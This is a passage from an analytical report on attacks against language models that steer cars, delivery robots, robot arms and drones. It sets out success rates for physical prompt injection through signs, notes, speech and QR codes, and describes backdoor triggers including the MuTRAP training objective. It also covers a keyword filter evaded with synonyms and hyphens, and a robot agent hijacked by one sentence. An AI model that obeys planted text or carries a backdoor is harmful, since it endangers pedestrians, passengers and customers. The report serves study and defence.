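Later studies removed some of the advantages that CHAI gives the attacker. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker cannot test the target system and knows only public facts, such as the name of the system or model, but not the user's request or the task. The attacker chooses text in advance that many models read and follow reliably, then places it where it is likely to draw a model's attention.

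This attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of cases across ten models in simulated homes and cities. With a camera on a real ground vehicle, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, including tests with rotated text, changed lighting and motion blur. These rates measure the attack's effect on the model's output, which is the attacker's target in this study. They don't measure where the vehicle went.

Ling and colleagues also found that models were more likely to follow a sign that addressed them by name. In their example, they told four models that each was named Nova, then varied the text in a picture. Companies often advertise their assistant's name, so attackers would usually know it.

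Printed notes are less effective when their words and colours have not been optimised for a particular model. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed 20 such notes, one at a time, on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. Some notes looked like ordinary labels, some changed the sorting rule, some claimed to come from an operator or safety system, and some contradicted the task. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

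This study had 5,670 trials and included a friendly, irrelevant note as a control, which the CHAI car test lacked. But the researchers ran each combination of model, note, command and table layout ten times with settings that removed most of the randomness, so the trials covered far fewer distinct situations. The models planned from photographs, and the arm did not carry out the plans.

Samarakoon and colleagues checked whether each model mentioned the note in its reasons. The models did so in nearly all successful attacks, but they also often mentioned a note and still did the original task. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is good at rejecting notes or that it tends to miss them. This difference matters for a car because a model that overlooks malicious signs may also overlook a road worker's board.

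GPT-5 seems to have had this second problem in tests by Chang and colleagues. It could read text in images well, but in one comparison it acted on none of the misleading messages and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. The messages were small white text in the corner of each image, so a large roadside sign might have had more effect.

More recent models can still follow malicious text in images. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports an attack that made GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produce malicious tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to act, at least 47% of the time. The targets were software agents, but planners for robots often use the same format, with functions such as "drive" and "stop". Progress since GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to have solved the problem, though the result does not give a success rate for street signs.

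Simulated tests can also overstate the risk outdoors. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on images from AI glasses in more than 200 real places. The highest attack success rate was 96% in simulated settings but 60% in real ones. In one scenario, a visually impaired person asks whether the way ahead is safe, and text near a flight of stairs makes the glasses report that the ground is flat. Some attacks used foreign-language or fluorescent text that people nearby might not understand or notice.

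### Speech and QR codes on walking robots

In August 2026, the security team BT6 demonstrated what it called "Kinetic Prompt Injection" at Black Hat USA, a computer security conference. The team used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, Google models for reasoning about physical scenes. According to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), BT6 influenced the robot through its standard camera and microphone, without hacking its controller, stealing a password or changing its firmware.

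In one test, people spoke near the robot, and the model treated their words as part of its context, which could lead the robot to choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech. In another test, the team showed the robot a QR code that instructed it to find a person in certain clothing, run up to them and jump. Bystanders can't read a QR code by eye, so they would not know what the robot had been asked to do.

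Antipov's headline describes an attack on a person, but the article reports only that the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. The demonstration is good evidence that the technique can work on real hardware, but the article gives no success rates or number of trials, so it doesn't show how reliable the technique is. It is also unclear whether anyone sells this combination of robot and model.

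BT6 described three ways the robot could fail. An outside instruction could make it move in ways that conflict with its task or safety rules. An attacker could in effect replace the operator as the source of commands. The robot could also ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of something it had already heard or seen. This last failure may be the most dangerous in a street. If the operator's order to stop goes through the same model, the attacker's earlier words might affect how the model handles that order.

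The team also examined the Go2's firmware and reported a command that turns off obstacle avoidance and a skill whose name refers to attacking people, though the name alone does not establish what the skill does. BT6 also found weaknesses in the robot's Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and update systems, but exploiting those requires more conventional hacking.

Spoken commands can also give attackers access to the rest of a robot's system. At a December 2025 event of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, researchers presented an attack on a Unitree humanoid. CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit* describes how a single spoken or typed sentence subverted the robot's LLM agent and let the researchers run their own code with full system privileges. An attacker with that access no longer needs to manipulate the model.

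*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) notes that people easily notice spoken attack commands and that such commands work poorly in complex sound environments, which would include most busy streets. It instead hides a signal under the user's own speech and the background noise. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) uses near-ultrasonic sound that people can't hear but that becomes intelligible speech inside the microphone. It lists in-vehicle systems among the current uses of speech-driven models. High-frequency sound fades quickly with distance, so a device inside the cabin would probably be a greater threat to a car than a loudspeaker across the road.

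### How far the results apply to vehicles in service

None of these studies tested a commercial robotaxi. CHAI targeted off-the-shelf models, whereas Waymo trains its own for driving. Burbano and colleagues argue that training a model for a specific task does not in itself protect it. They left the effect of training against such attacks for future work.

The assumption that the attacker knows the system prompt may matter less than it appears, since Ling and colleagues had high success rates without it. A bigger difference is that the VLM's answer was the decision in the CHAI tests, while in Waymo's design it is only one influence on the path. A sign can't remove a pedestrian from the lidar data, so an instruction to drive through a crossing would probably fail unless other parts of the system failed too.

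A false closure notice could be harder to reject. Lidar can show that a lane is empty but not that it is legally open, and treating the notice as genuine seems the cautious choice. For a vehicle like Waymo's, a needless stop or detour is therefore a more plausible result of a malicious sign than a collision. Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring proof of who wrote a sign would not easily solve this, because machines in public places have to deal with people who aren't known in advance.

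As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of anyone using a sign, speech or a QR code to hijack a language model in a street vehicle, delivery robot or drone in regular service. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. An attacker could show a message on a portable screen and then delete it, and a car's wrong turn might look like an ordinary mistake. The operator could tell the difference only if it had kept both the camera images and the model's output from that moment.

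## Planted triggers, false sensor reports and forged commands

Attackers can also make a machine move wrongly without showing it a persuasive sign. They can tamper with its model during training so that an ordinary-looking detail triggers a planted response. They can use false sensor data to give the model a wrong description of the street. They can also break into the machine, bypass the model and send commands as if they were the operator. Researchers have demonstrated all three attacks, but only the break-ins worked on unmodified commercial robots.

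### Backdoors in driving models

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that stays hidden until a particular trigger activates it. Developers usually fine-tune a general model on examples of their own task. An attacker who can alter some of those examples, perhaps by working for a labelling contractor or tampering with a public dataset, can pair the trigger with a wrong answer. The model then learns to give that answer when the trigger appears, along with learning the task.

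Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, planted a two-part trigger in DriveVLM, a small model that answers questions about images from a car's six cameras. The first part was graffiti, which an image generator painted onto walls in the images. Its style and position varied, so the model had to learn to respond to graffiti in general rather than to one design. The second part was a change of language, such as asking the question in Chinese instead of English.

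The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer when the researchers had altered 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning examples.

| Trigger | Smaller model (2.5% / 5% / 10%) | Larger model (2.5% / 5% / 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 10% / 15% / 65% | 5% / 10% / 20% |
| Language only | 60% / 95% / 100% | 95% / 90% / 100% |
| Both | 75% / 85% / 100% | 75% / 95% / 100% |

Most of the effect came from the change of language. That makes the attack less useful to a stranger, who can paint a wall but usually can't choose the language of the question. In a car, the question would come from a passenger or the developer's own software. The differences between the last two rows may be mostly noise, because every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each test used as few as 20 triggered examples.

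The backdoor would be hard to find by testing the model's normal performance. With both parts of the trigger planted, the models gave the planted answer to fewer than 1% of clean examples. The smaller model's score for matching the wording of reference answers rose from 62.0 to between 63.5 and 65.5, although two other measures of answer quality fell slightly. Together, these results suggest that the backdoor did little harm to ordinary answers, though Wang and colleagues emphasise the improvement.

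The clean examples do not show what happens when only half the trigger is present. If a Chinese question alone often set off the planted answer, Chinese-speaking passengers might expose the backdoor by accident. The success rates are based on text answers about edited photographs, so they do not measure how often a car would make a wrong manoeuvre.

### Trigger words in robot task planners

A trigger can also be a made-up word in a robot's instructions. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked household robots that get their plans from an LLM on a central server. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a short block of numbers tuned to its job, which acts like extra words in the prompt. The attacker either supplies the data for tuning the soft prompt or does the tuning, and doesn't need to tamper with the server's model or the robot's hardware.

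The tuning minimises the sum of two losses:

L(F(P ⊕ x), y) + L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y′)

F is the server's model, P is the soft prompt, x is the task and τ is the trigger word. The correct plan is y, and the attacker's harmful plan is y′. The first term keeps the robot useful in normal operation, and the second makes it produce y′ whenever the trigger word appears.

Across seven models, the trigger words produced 97% to 100% of the planted steps. Without the trigger words, the planners almost never produced harmful steps, and their average success on six simulated household tasks was about the same as untampered planners'.

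Al Nahian and colleagues used optimisation to choose trigger words, which reduced false activations when they planted many triggers in one model. With ten conventional triggers, words that were not triggers also set off the harmful plan in 71.6% of tests, often enough that an owner would soon notice. With ten optimised triggers, such words set it off in 2.5% of tests.

The researchers also ran the attack on a real robot arm in a laboratory. When they told it to serve an apple and added the trigger word, the planner produced a plan that ended with cutting a hand. The arm carried it out on a toy hand with a toy knife.

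Once the robot is in service, the attacker still has to get the trigger word into its instructions. For a delivery robot, a customer's note might be enough. The study covered only household tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so its success rates may not apply to a street robot with a larger model.

### What PROTEA catches and misses

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence that checks the plan instead of looking for the backdoor. Software first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the surroundings. An LLM judge then examines each action together with the actions before it. If the judge finds no harm, another model call updates the description, for instance by recording that a cup now contains bleach. This record should help when steps that look harmless add up to something dangerous, such as later serving coffee in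 that cup.

Altaweel and colleagues started with 750 ordinary household plans and created harmful versions by inserting dangerous steps, sometimes far apart. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check, in which the same judge read the whole plan once. "Caught" is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge | Caught, one reading | Correct alarms, one reading | Caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
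|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler check but raised more false alarms. It sometimes flagged a robot for approaching a bin or throwing away clean towels. PROTEA was more useful with weaker judges such as Mixtral and Phi-4, which caught only about half the harmful plans in one reading. Checking each step raised that share substantially.

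False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in everyday use. Almost every plan a working robot makes is harmless, so even a low rate of mistaken objections could produce far more false alarms than correct warnings.

PROTEA helped the judges with plans that lost something important, such as keys, a wallet or a phone, but this was still the hardest kind of harm to detect. This suggests that judges could also miss harmful delivery plans, because leaving a parcel at the wrong door takes the same ordinary steps as leaving it at the right one.

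Altaweel and colleagues did not test PROTEA on plans from a planner with a MuTRAP backdoor. PROTEA also depends on a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the surroundings. If an attacker has falsified the sensor data, the judge will check the plan against the wrong scene.

### Invented obstacles in the lidar data

Dorzhiev's 2026 study, in which text sent a simulated robot to the wrong zone, also tested false lidar data. A program divided the area around the robot into eight sectors and described in words whether each was clear or blocked. The robot's software put this description into the system prompt, and the model chose whether to drive forward, turn or stop.

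The attack sent invented lidar scans to that program. When the scans showed an obstacle in front of the robot, DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned left. It stopped when they showed obstacles on every side, and also when they showed obstacles everywhere except straight ahead. Each false scene worked in all 30 runs.

This perfect score is less alarming than it looks. A conventional planner would also turn or stop for an obstacle that its lidar reported, so two of the three results reveal little about language models. The third suggests that the model gave too much weight to the blocked sectors. The simulation had no live lidar feed, so Dorzhiev did not test how the model would handle a mixture of genuine and false scans, which a working robot might receive.

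The attacker needs access to the messages that pass between the robot's programs. Dorzhiev's robot used ROS 2, a common open-source robotics framework, without the optional security features that verify who sent a message. Anyone with this access could also command the motors directly, but false scans are harder to detect because the logs show a robot responding sensibly to an obstacle. Commercial robots can have the same weakness. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, used unauthenticated messages of this kind to take full control of a Unitree Go2.

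### A filter that never checks the lidar

Dorzhiev also built a "semantic firewall", a filter for text that the robot reads or hears. It first looks for suspicious words and formatting, and blocks any message that names both zones. It sends other suspicious messages to a language model, which decides whether they are malicious. The filter does not check lidar data, so it did not protect against the invented obstacles.

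The filter blocked all the known attack patterns. Dorzhiev then disguised the commands in 19 ways and tried each 30 times. In 58 of the 570 attempts, the command passed the filter and the robot obeyed it. All 58 came from two disguises, one that used synonyms missing from the filter's word list and one that broke the command up with hyphens. Three other disguises passed the filter, but the robot's model did not carry out the command.

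None of the successful messages looked suspicious enough to reach the second model, so in practice the robot's security depended on the word list. The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone. A rule against naming two places could also block a legitimate correction, such as a customer asking for a parcel to go to the side entrance instead of the front door.

### Breaking in as the operator

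Some attackers can take over a robot without influencing its model or sensors. UniPwn, a set of flaws that researchers disclosed on September 20, 2025, let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 walking robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that owners use Bluetooth to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. Unitree protected this step with encryption keys built into the robots' software, and the robots ran commands hidden in the Wi-Fi settings without checking them.

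The robots all used the same keys, so an attacker who learned them from one robot could use them on any other. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, notes that the four models share firmware, which is why one flaw affected them all.

The attack can also spread over Bluetooth, because an infected robot can search for others within range and take them over without the attacker being there. If delivery robots return to the same depot each night, one infection in the street could reach many of them by morning. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by a hackers' group, describes a similar risk, where someone takes over a robot at a hostage scene and walks it towards others. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2 when the flaw became public. However, the researchers described a spreading infection only as a possibility, and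 their published demonstration just rebooted a robot.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One began over a local network and the other over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth attack needed a key for the particular robot, but Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid account, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Giving each robot its own key therefore did not protect the fleet, because an attacker could get all the keys from one service. Laflamme showed the attack spreading between two robots in one room.

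### What Unitree has fixed

In July 2026, before Laflamme published the August attack, Unitree closed its easiest route by making the company's cloud service check that an account owned the robot whose key it requested. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable to the Bluetooth attack. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on September 1, and it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked.

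It is less clear whether UniPwn has been fixed. On September 29, 2025, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes for recently reported flaws and would release them soon. AHA! found on October 7 that recent updates had not fixed the flaw it was tracking. The 2026 attack relied on a key specific to each robot, which suggests that Unitree had by then stopped using one shared Bluetooth key for the G1 EDU, but this does not show whether older robots in use have received a fix.

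In February 2026, NVD recorded a weakness in Unitree's robots that could let someone alter a firmware update in a way the robot would accept as genuine, though there was no publicly documented way to install the altered update without the owner's knowledge. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another critical flaw in the Go2, published on October 24, with no known attacks using it.

Other manufacturers have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new database of robot flaws in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries have confirmed fixes. In Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a walking robot that armed forces and security teams use, one flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without a password, and another could stop the real operator from regaining control. The Spanish agency had no fix on record for either.

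### Access, reach and better models

| Route | What the attacker needs | How far it could reach | Would a better language model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Access to training data or tuning, and a way to present the trigger | Every machine that uses the tampered model or soft prompt | Probably not |
| False lidar data | Access to messages inside the robot | Usually one robot | Perhaps, if it compares sensors |
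| Break-in | Bluetooth range, a local network or a cloud account, depending on the flaw | One robot or a whole fleet | Usually not |

A backdoor could return after the language model is replaced, because the developer might fine-tune the new model on the same altered data. Controlling who can change that data would be more effective. A better model might notice that the cameras show an empty road where false lidar data shows an obstacle. But cameras also miss real obstacles, so letting the model overrule the lidar could cause a collision. Requiring robot programs to verify who sent each message would block the false data before it reached the model.

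A break-in normally bypasses the language model, so the useful defences are separate keys, carefully built cloud services and fast software updates. In one exception, researchers took over a humanoid robot with one sentence to its LLM agent. CCC reports that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service extended that attack to any of the company's robots connected to the internet. A model that rejected the sentence would have stopped the attack through the agent, as would software that gave the agent no way to run commands with full system privileges.

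## What a wrong instruction costs in driving and delivery

A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn can end up in front of a bus, while a warehouse robot usually just ends up in the wrong aisle. Machines in streets often move faster than machines indoors, and they share the space with people who never agreed to take part. Their routes are also long enough for small error rates to add up.

Delivery robots had several accidents in 2025 and 2026 that show what a wrong movement can do in a public place. The reported causes were ordinary faults, so the accidents are not evidence of attacks. The companies' explanations involve sensors, predictions and hardware rather than language models.

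### Energy and delay

To stop, a moving machine has to lose its kinetic energy, which is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass in kilograms and v is its speed in metres per second. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it. A 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h carries about 193 kilojoules (kJ). A 50 kg pavement robot at 6 km/h carries about 69 joules, roughly the same as a person walking.

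Some delivery robots fall between these two. Dot, a robot that the American delivery company DoorDash operates around Phoenix, uses roads, bike lanes and pavements. It has a top speed of 20 mph (32 km/h), according to DoorDash (2025), and weighs 350 pounds (159 kg), according to Fortune (2025).

| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Distance covered in one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 kg | 50 km/h | 193 kJ | 13.9 m |
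| Dot at top speed | 159 kg | 32 km/h | 6.3 kJ | 8.9 m |
| Dot at walking speed | 159 kg | 6 km/h | 0.22 kJ | 1.7 m |
| Pavement robot | 50 kg | 6 km/h | 0.07 kJ | 1.7 m |

DoorDash's delivery robot, Dot, travels at biking speeds on roads and walking speeds on pavements, according to the company's *Meet Dot*. If an attacker could make Dot treat a pavement as a bike lane, it might move among pedestrians with almost 30 times the kinetic energy it has at walking speed. DoorDash does not say whether a language model has any part in distinguishing pavements from bike lanes.

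The last column shows how far each machine travels if a wrong instruction goes uncorrected for one second. For a car, that distance can decide whether it hits someone. Suppose a pedestrian stands 14 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can slow by 7 m/s every second, a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road. The car needs 13.8 m to stop, so it stops just short of the pedestrian if it brakes immediately. If a misleading sign delays braking by half a second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. If the delay is a full second, the car has barely begun to slow down when it hits them.

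### What those speeds do to a pedestrian

A pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is much more likely to die than one hit at 35 km/h. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian. They estimated a 10% risk of death at 50 km/h, 25% at 59 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. The risk at 32 km/h was about 1%, according to *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurer-funded body where both researchers work.

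Serious injuries become common at lower speeds. The risk was 10% at 24 km/h, 18% at 32 km/h and about 50% at 48 km/h. A model that delays braking can therefore cause lasting damage even without a high-speed crash.

These are averages for American vehicles and for pedestrians aged 16 or over, so they do not cover children. The risk also depends on the vehicle's shape. At 27 mph (43 km/h), a pickup of median height had a 62% chance of causing a serious injury, compared with 30% for a car of median height.

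Weight matters much less than the energy formula suggests, because, as IIHS points out, even a small car vastly outweighs a person. A rough calculation shows why. If a machine of mass M travelling at speed v hits a stationary person of mass m, and the two then move together, their shared speed is

v′ = v × M / (M + m)

For a 75 kg person, the shared speed is 48 km/h with the 2,000 kg car and would be almost the same with a car half that weight. It is 22 km/h with Dot at top speed and 2.4 km/h with the pavement robot. The calculation ignores the machine's shape and where it hits the body, but it suggests that Dot on a road is more like a slow car than a small pavement robot.

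### Bystanders and other traffic

Indoors, the people at risk are usually few, and they know the robot is there. A warehouse operator can keep visitors out, train the staff and put an emergency stop button within reach. In a home, the owner at least chose to have the robot. Some indoor robots are still dangerous despite their low energy, since a robot arm holding a knife can hurt someone at walking speed or less.

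A street has no closed perimeter, and a machine there can hurt people it never touches. On October 26, 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The injuries came from the sudden braking of the much heavier bus and had little to do with the robot's own energy.

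Starship Technologies, which operated the robot, said the robot had misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It then routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Tallinn's transport company alleged that the robot had left the scene before the police arrived. Starship replied that its data showed the robot had moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

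Starship has an interest in blaming the surroundings, and when the first reports appeared, the police had not yet established what happened. If the explanation is right, an advertisement not designed to mislead robots helped send one into traffic. Someone trying to cause this deliberately could choose the place, brightness and timing.

Stopping in the wrong place can be just as dangerous. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) records that in January 2026 a hardware failure left a Coco delivery robot stuck on railway tracks in Miami, where a train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. The same failure on an empty pavement would have done little more than delay a meal delivery, so a route error that takes a robot across a railway can make a later, unrelated fault serious.

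### How errors accumulate along a route

Suppose a route has 20 junctions, and the machine makes the right choice at each one with probability p. If the choices are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

P(route) = p²⁰

If a machine chooses correctly at each junction with probability p, and its choices are independent, the probability that it completes a 20-junction route without a mistake is p^20. This is 82% when p is 0.99 and 36% when p is 0.95. To complete 99% of such routes without a mistake, the machine would need p to be about 0.9995, or one wrong choice in every 2,000 junctions. On a warehouse route with three turns, a robot would complete 86% of its trips correctly even with p at 0.95.

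The formula gives the chance of a trip with no errors, but a machine can make an error and still arrive. Ordinary navigation software calculates a new route after a missed turn, so one mistake may delay the trip by only a few minutes. But if an attacker has changed the address, the same rerouting will reliably bring the machine to the wrong place.

Under attack, the choices at different junctions are no longer independent. In VELMA, for example, one string added to the directions can affect every junction. If an attack like this lowered the chance of a correct choice at each junction from 99% to 90%, the chance of following a 20-junction route correctly would fall from 82% to 12%.

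An attacker with a sign needs to affect only one junction, and can pick the one where a mistake does the most harm. Suppose the sign works 80% of the time and the machine still gets the other 19 junctions right with probability 0.99. The chance of a correct route is then

0.20 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%

The machine's average accuracy over the 20 junctions would still be about 95%, so averages can hide an attack, especially over many trips. A fleet could also average 95% if 5% of its trips went wrong at every junction and the rest were perfect. It would complete 95% of its routes, far more than the 36% that the formula predicts, so its record would look better. But if an attacker chose which trips failed, the average would not measure the risk to the attacker's intended victim.

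Several faults can also occur at once without an attacker. On March 22, 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago and shattered it. The company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. If each system independently missed one obstacle in a hundred, all three would miss the same obstacle once in a million. The actual risk was higher because all three failed to detect the same material.

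Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, broke a different shelter in the same city. Coco's robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries without a similar incident, the company said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, so there was little warning of this crash in their record. Coco was still investigating the cause, and the two crashes may have had different causes.

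### Injuries and blocked pavements

A slow robot can injure someone by knocking them over, because most of the harm comes from the fall. In an accident at Arizona State University before 2025, a Starship robot abruptly changed direction and knocked down an employee, then reversed towards the victim on the ground, according to a police report that 404 Media obtained. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a lawsuit that appears to concern the same accident. In such a case, a robot that stayed still after the first impact would be safer than one that tried to continue its delivery.

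Cyclists face a greater risk because their own speed adds to the force of a collision. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. The entry is an AI-generated summary and does not describe how the crash happened, so it is better evidence that such injuries occur than of what causes them.

The same entry reports that residents found pavements blocked. A wheelchair user who can't get past a robot may have to go back or enter the road. In September 2025 a Serve robot in West Hollywood cut into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was using a mobility scooter, and then stopped abruptly. The robot touched the scooter. Chaney said the jolt could have made him fall if he had been on crutches, according to Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility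 Scooter*.

Serve said that the robot had wrongly predicted what a pedestrian was about to do and had made a fail-safe stop. But the stop left the robot in Chaney's way. An attacker would probably find it much easier to block a pavement than to cause a collision, because the robot's safety functions are already designed to favour stopping. The attacker would only have to make its software uncertain whether the robot could continue. An attack that stalled many robots at once could obstruct a whole district.

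More people are being exposed to these problems. In July 2026 Washington's transport department gave Serve and Coco permits to deliver food in the core of the city, bringing the number of permitted companies to three, according to its *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026). Pedestrians are less likely to have room to walk around a stopped robot on a crowded city pavement than in a quiet suburb.

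### Stolen and misdirected cargo

A delivery robot can drive safely and legally to an address that an attacker has chosen, so collision avoidance does not protect against this attack. A locked compartment may offer some protection. Customers unlock the compartment on DoorDash's robot, Dot, through the DoorDash app. An attacker who changed only the destination would therefore have to force the compartment open, or also gain control of the customer's account or the software that decides who may unlock it. If a company let one language model both change addresses and authorise unlocking, a single malicious delivery note might be enough to steal the order. Giving those permissions to separate systems would force the attacker to defeat both.

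Diverting the robot to a quieter place can still help a thief who is willing to break the lock or steal the whole machine, which is probably worth far more than a takeaway meal. People already steal delivery robots without manipulating them, and 404 Media obtained another police report about one that was stolen and returned safely.

The harm from a misdirected parcel depends on its contents. A misdelivered pizza means a refund, while a misdelivered prescription could leave someone without medicine and reveal their condition to a stranger. The customer may notice the mistake before the company does, because the robot's logs will record a normal trip and a successful delivery.

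A false destination is even more serious when a passenger is aboard. An attacker who chooses where a robotaxi stops also chooses where its passenger gets out, and the passenger has no steering wheel to use. A Tesla driver can override a wrong destination, but only after noticing it.

### Drones over people

A drone has energy because of its height as well as its speed. A 5 kg drone hovering 40 m above a street has about 2 kJ of potential energy (its mass times gravity times its height), almost 30 times the energy of the pavement robot. If it lost all lift, it would hit the ground at about 100 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Air resistance would slow the fall, but the people below would still have little warning.

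A drone also has fewer safe ways to stop than a pavement robot, which can brake and wait. A hovering drone uses up its battery and must eventually land. A malicious sign could influence where it lands, as in CHAI's simulated tests. The drone could then bring its propellers down among people even if its flight controls worked perfectly.

Height gives a drone some protection, because someone on the pavement cannot easily touch it, block it or speak to it. A drone that chose its landing place from a fixed list, instead of by interpreting the scene, would also be harder to misdirect with a sign. It would still need a way to detect people standing at the landing place.

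### Waymo's crash record

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
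| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

This means about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted from the benchmark. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and adjusts for Waymo driving more in some parts of a city than in others.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and outsiders can download the data. A separate analysis, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that from 2021 to 2024 Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. That study covered about 50 million miles and only 64 driverless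 crashes, so its results for single cities are less certain. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo's record has limits even as a measure of ordinary safety. It covers only surface streets, not motorways, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The company also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too. If a bus stopped in time to avoid hitting a Waymo car but its passengers fell, their injuries would not appear in the comparison.

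Rear-end crashes had the smallest reduction in injuries among the crash types where the reduction was statistically significant. Waymo's cars were involved in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, against a benchmark of 169. These totals do not show who hit whom. A false sign that makes a car stop without warning could lead to this kind of crash.

The results also can't be assumed to hold for other companies' vehicles. IIHS notes that it is impossible to calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

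### The case for language models in rare situations

Taking VLMs out of street machines would prevent some attacks, but it might also make the machines worse at handling unusual scenes, such as Waymo's example of a burning car or the accidents in Chicago and Tallinn. A model that recognised a bus shelter from its roof and bench could infer that there was probably glass between the posts, even if no sensor detected any. A model that could identify an advertisement might be less likely to mistake its light for a signal.

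Nobody has shown that a VLM would have prevented either accident. Serve responded to the Chicago crash by changing how its robots operate near bus shelters and updating their perception software and hardware. A rule about shelters is easier to test than a model's general knowledge, but it helps only with shelters, so a different kind of accident would require a new rule.

Waymo is cautious about large models. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads the company's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a machine in the physical world has no "refresh" button. He added, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard. Axios notes that stricter standards would also favour Waymo over newer rivals. The company has still kept its advisory VLM, in a design Tsui calls "thinking fast, thinking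 slow".

This is a reasonable compromise, but Waymo's crash record does not show how much it helps, because the company does not publish separate figures for the VLM.

### Why a good record does not measure security

A crash record describes the conditions that a vehicle has met, and an attacker creates conditions that it hasn't. The difference is easier to see if the crash rate has two parts:

R = R₀ + λh

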